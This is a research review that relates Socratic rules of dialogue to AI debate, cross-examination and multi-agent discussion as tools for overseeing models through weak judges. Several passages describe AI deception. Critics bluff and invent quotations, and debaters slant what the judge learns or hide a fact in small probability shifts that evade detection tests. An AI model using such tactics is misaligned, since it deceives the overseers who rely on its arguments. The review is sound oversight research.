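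The fine works only if the person checking can recognise a spurious attack. This is easy if the critic says a program fails on a particular input, because anyone can run the program. It is much harder if the critic says an experiment has an uncontrolled variable. Developers could start by fining critics for invented quotations, which the critics in Kenton and colleagues' study often used against the weakened judge. Software can compare a quotation with the original text, as it did in the debates about stories.

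### Short answers, questions and changing places

Kenton and colleagues tried something like Socrates' demand for short answers by telling a proposer with no critic to write its solution in numbered steps of limited length. Its accuracy peaked lower than that of a proposer that could write freely, then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that following the format took effort the model needed for the mathematics. But the experiment tests only half of Socrates' rule, because he wanted short answers so that someone could question each one, and no one questioned the proposer's steps.

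Letting the judge ask questions has not helped much either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that allowing the judge to question the speakers between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy in a preliminary test. Khan and colleagues had found the same with human judges. Socrates was exceptionally good at choosing questions, and a weak judge may not know what to ask.

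Questioning a single adviser can also fail to make people's judgments more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among those who heard a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who consulted one adviser. People who consulted one adviser also tended to become more confident, whether or not they were right.

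*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter way to question one adviser. The person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, however convincing the adviser sounds, and each check has a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were one in two and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass ten of them less than once in a thousand attempts. As in the elenchus, the questioner need not trust the answerer or know the answer. However, she needs checks she can carry out, and she may have none when the subject is unfamiliar.

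An opponent usually knows better than the judge where to look for a mistake. This is a reason to let the other debater cross-examine, as long as the speaker's copy may qualify its answers, which Euthydemus refused to allow.

Socrates also wanted the questioner and the answerer to change places, and there is good evidence for an AI version of this rule. When the debaters spoke in turn in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said, and nobody could answer its last statement. Organisers can remove this advantage by running each debate in both orders, which doubles the number of debates. They can also have the speakers write at the same time, but then neither can answer the other until the next round.

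### Inquiry without a judge

Socrates told Glaucon that they would need no judges if they agreed on each step as they went. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues introduced a similar procedure for AI, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They found that this improved reasoning and factual accuracy. No model has to defend a position, so the procedure is closer to a cooperative discussion than a debate.

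Later work suggests that much of the improvement came from majority voting. Suppose three of five models are right. If each then adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, each has a 60% chance of being right, so their average accuracy stays the same. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reaches the same conclusion under the more realistic assumption that each participant treats the others' answers as evidence. In its analysis, a participant's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the next round equals its present value. Discussion therefore doesn't make participants more accurate on average, and the group gains only by taking a majority vote, which it could have done before the discussion.

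But participants can also examine the reasoning they read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this to the model:

expected new belief = old belief + δ / (S + C)

"Belief" is the probability that a participant gives to the right answer, and δ measures how much its own examination favours that answer, beyond what it already believed. S is the weight of everything it has considered before, and C is the weight of what it considers in this round. If δ is zero, discussion does not raise belief in the right answer on average. If δ is positive, that belief grows, but more slowly each round because S keeps increasing. Meanwhile, the participants become more alike, so combining their votes helps less. This may be why discussion often helps only in the first rounds.

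The researchers tried to increase δ by training. A model solved a mathematics problem several times, read two of its own solutions, which often disagreed, and gave a final answer. It was rewarded if that answer was correct, whichever solution it had sided with. Models trained this way did better both in discussions and alone. This is the most Socratic of the training methods discussed here, since a model gains nothing by defending a mistake, but it requires problems with known answers.

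Discussion can still lead a group to the wrong answer. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models that began in a correct majority nearly always ended up right, but those that faced a wrong majority did much worse, and weaker models tended to defer to it. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a finding that weak models corrected only 3.6% of biased positions during discussion.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win the others over. In their model, a participant that disagrees with the majority hides its opinion with probability c. If it does, it comes to believe the majority's answer with probability a. Open disagreement makes participants reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this leads them to the right answer than to the wrong one. When nearly everyone is wrong, the correct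 minority grows only if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c* is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 16% a round when participants hide 40% of their disagreements, and shrinks by 17% a round when they hide 70%.

The researchers then tested nine language models on group problems in which each member had different clues and needed the others' to find the answer. They compared what each model told the group with its private answer. Models hid fewer disagreements when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Groups gained more from discussion when their members hid less. This is some of the best evidence for the sincerity rule in AI systems, provided that a private answer is a fair substitute for a belief.

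Honesty was not enough for models that reason at length before they answer. They often stated their disagreement openly but then adopted the majority's answer. They also tended to share only the clues that supported their own answer. The groups gained more from discussion when the reasoning was switched off.

Discussion can also remove disagreement that helps people find a group's mistakes, as Shu (2026) shows in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*. Seven models judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then after reading each other's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 programs that Shu could follow through every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the exchange, at least one judge had dissented on two-thirds of the panel's mistakes. After three rounds, the panel was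 unanimous on every mistake, so a developer could no longer use disagreement to find the verdicts that most needed checking.

Conformity doesn't explain all of the rise in unanimity, even though 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them anyone else's verdict, this produced about 80% of the same rise. Showing them the verdicts without the reasons produced about 92%, so the reasons contributed very little. Shu recommends checking the verdicts before the judges reconsider or see each other's opinions, which requires nothing extra.

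Someone could also review the discussion and overrule a mistaken majority. Shu describes an attempt by He and colleagues to have another model do this, but fewer than half of its reversals were right. Adding a reviewer also brings back a judge who has to decide which speaker to believe.

### What else the judge learns

Socrates wanted the other person to understand the subject better, which takes more than reaching the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows how a debater can shape what the judge learns while the verdict stays correct. In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, but the debater who says so also wants the judge to think that poor maintenance caused the damage, so it chooses evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also points to poor maintenance.

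Suppose the bridge has four faults, three caused by bad design and one by poor maintenance, and each is serious enough to close it. A neutral inspector who describes one fault at random will describe a design fault three times out of four. An inspector who wants to blame the maintenance crew will always describe the maintenance fault. Both inspectors are telling the truth, including when they say the bridge is unsafe. The opponent, who is arguing that the bridge is safe, gains nothing by explaining what caused the faults.

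Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate, in which a speaker states the probability of each step. The speaker knows a hidden fact unrelated to the verdict and reveals it by shifting every probability slightly up or down. If the shifts are small enough, an honest opponent can't successfully object, and the speaker's chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. But the total information revealed grows in proportion to the length of the debate and the square of the size of the shifts.

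In the published protocol, when the final answer is no more sensitive than the individual steps (a K of 1), a move is "small enough" only if it is less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. If every step was otherwise a coin toss, the speaker would need about 1.4 million steps before someone who knew what to look for could guess the hidden fact 84% of the time. A debate in ordinary language gives a speaker much more freedom, and the bridge inspector needs only one sentence, so that example is more worrying than the theorem.

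The proposed remedy lets the opponent object to a persistent slant as well as to a single bad estimate. The judge then compares the speaker's average error over the last W steps with a limit that shrinks as W grows. W has to be at least 256 to catch the small moves that would otherwise pass, which means more checking for the judge. Because the test averages the errors, a slant that kept changing direction could probably go undetected. Holland and colleagues present the test as a partial remedy for one kind of slant.

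A more Socratic approach would reward speakers for what the listener learns. *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, quotes the philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Esa Saarinen, who proposed a game of questions in which a player scores higher if his final thesis is more informative. This scoring gives the players a reason to learn from each other. On its own, though, it would also reward a detailed falsehood over a vague truth, so the game needs some other way to rule out false theses.

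Organisers could instead question the judge after the debate about related matters that the speakers couldn't predict. Carro and colleagues did something similar with their related questions, but got no clear result. This approach would discourage a slant only on the matters someone thought to ask about.

*Socratic Method Revisited*, by Hashemi Tonekaboni and Soleymani, describes a system with no contest. The user states a belief, AI agents question it, offer counterexamples and help to revise it, and the user makes the final decision. Of these designs, this is the closest to what Socrates did with Cleinias. The paper illustrates the system with research and business planning but doesn't measure whether people end up with more accurate beliefs.

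### Can rules replace good faith?

Each Socratic rule has a part that organisers can enforce and, in most cases, a part that they have to leave to the speaker.

| Socratic rule | What organisers can enforce | What depends on the speaker's motive |
|---|---|---|
| Say what you believe | A choice of position, without information about the judge | Choosing the position it believes |
| Give way when refuted | Fines for attacks that a check shows to be spurious | Admitting a mistake that nobody else would find |
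| Give short answers | Length limits and the right to question a copy | Mentioning a qualification that hurts its case |
| Change places | Running the debate in both orders | Nothing |
| Help the listener understand | Tests for a persistent slant | Choosing the evidence she most needs |

One position is that the rules must work even for speakers acting in bad faith, because a weak judge can't tell which speakers are honest. Cooperative discussion fails this test, because two models with the same dishonest aim could agree with each other. A debate at least gives each model a reason to expose the other. On this view, Socratic rules are for friends, as Socrates told Meno. Nobody yet knows whether an advanced AI system would argue in good faith as a friend would.

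The opposite view is that rewarding debaters for winning creates the bad faith that the reward is meant to guard against. The critics that learned not to concede seem to support this view, but the proposers became more accurate under the same kind of reward. The difference seems to be that a critic could usually expose a wrong solution, while the rules didn't penalize a critic for bluffing. If so, the problem is less that debaters oppose each other than that they can make false statements without penalty, and penalties or automatic checks might reduce it without making the debaters cooperate.

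The evidence on instructions favours the first position. Mansuri and colleagues' models became more open when asked to be honest, but nothing in that experiment rewarded them for hiding their opinions. The critics' training did reward the opposite of what they were instructed to do, and they learned to do what was rewarded. If a Socratic rule exists only in a prompt, models will probably stop following it once they are rewarded for breaking it.

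The second position is stronger on what to reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues rewarded their models for being right, so training did not encourage them to defend wrong answers. A developer could train a model this way on problems with known answers, then use it to debate questions whose answers are unknown. But if training continued on those questions, the reward would again have to come from the judge, and the model would again be rewarded for any mistake the judge made in its favour.
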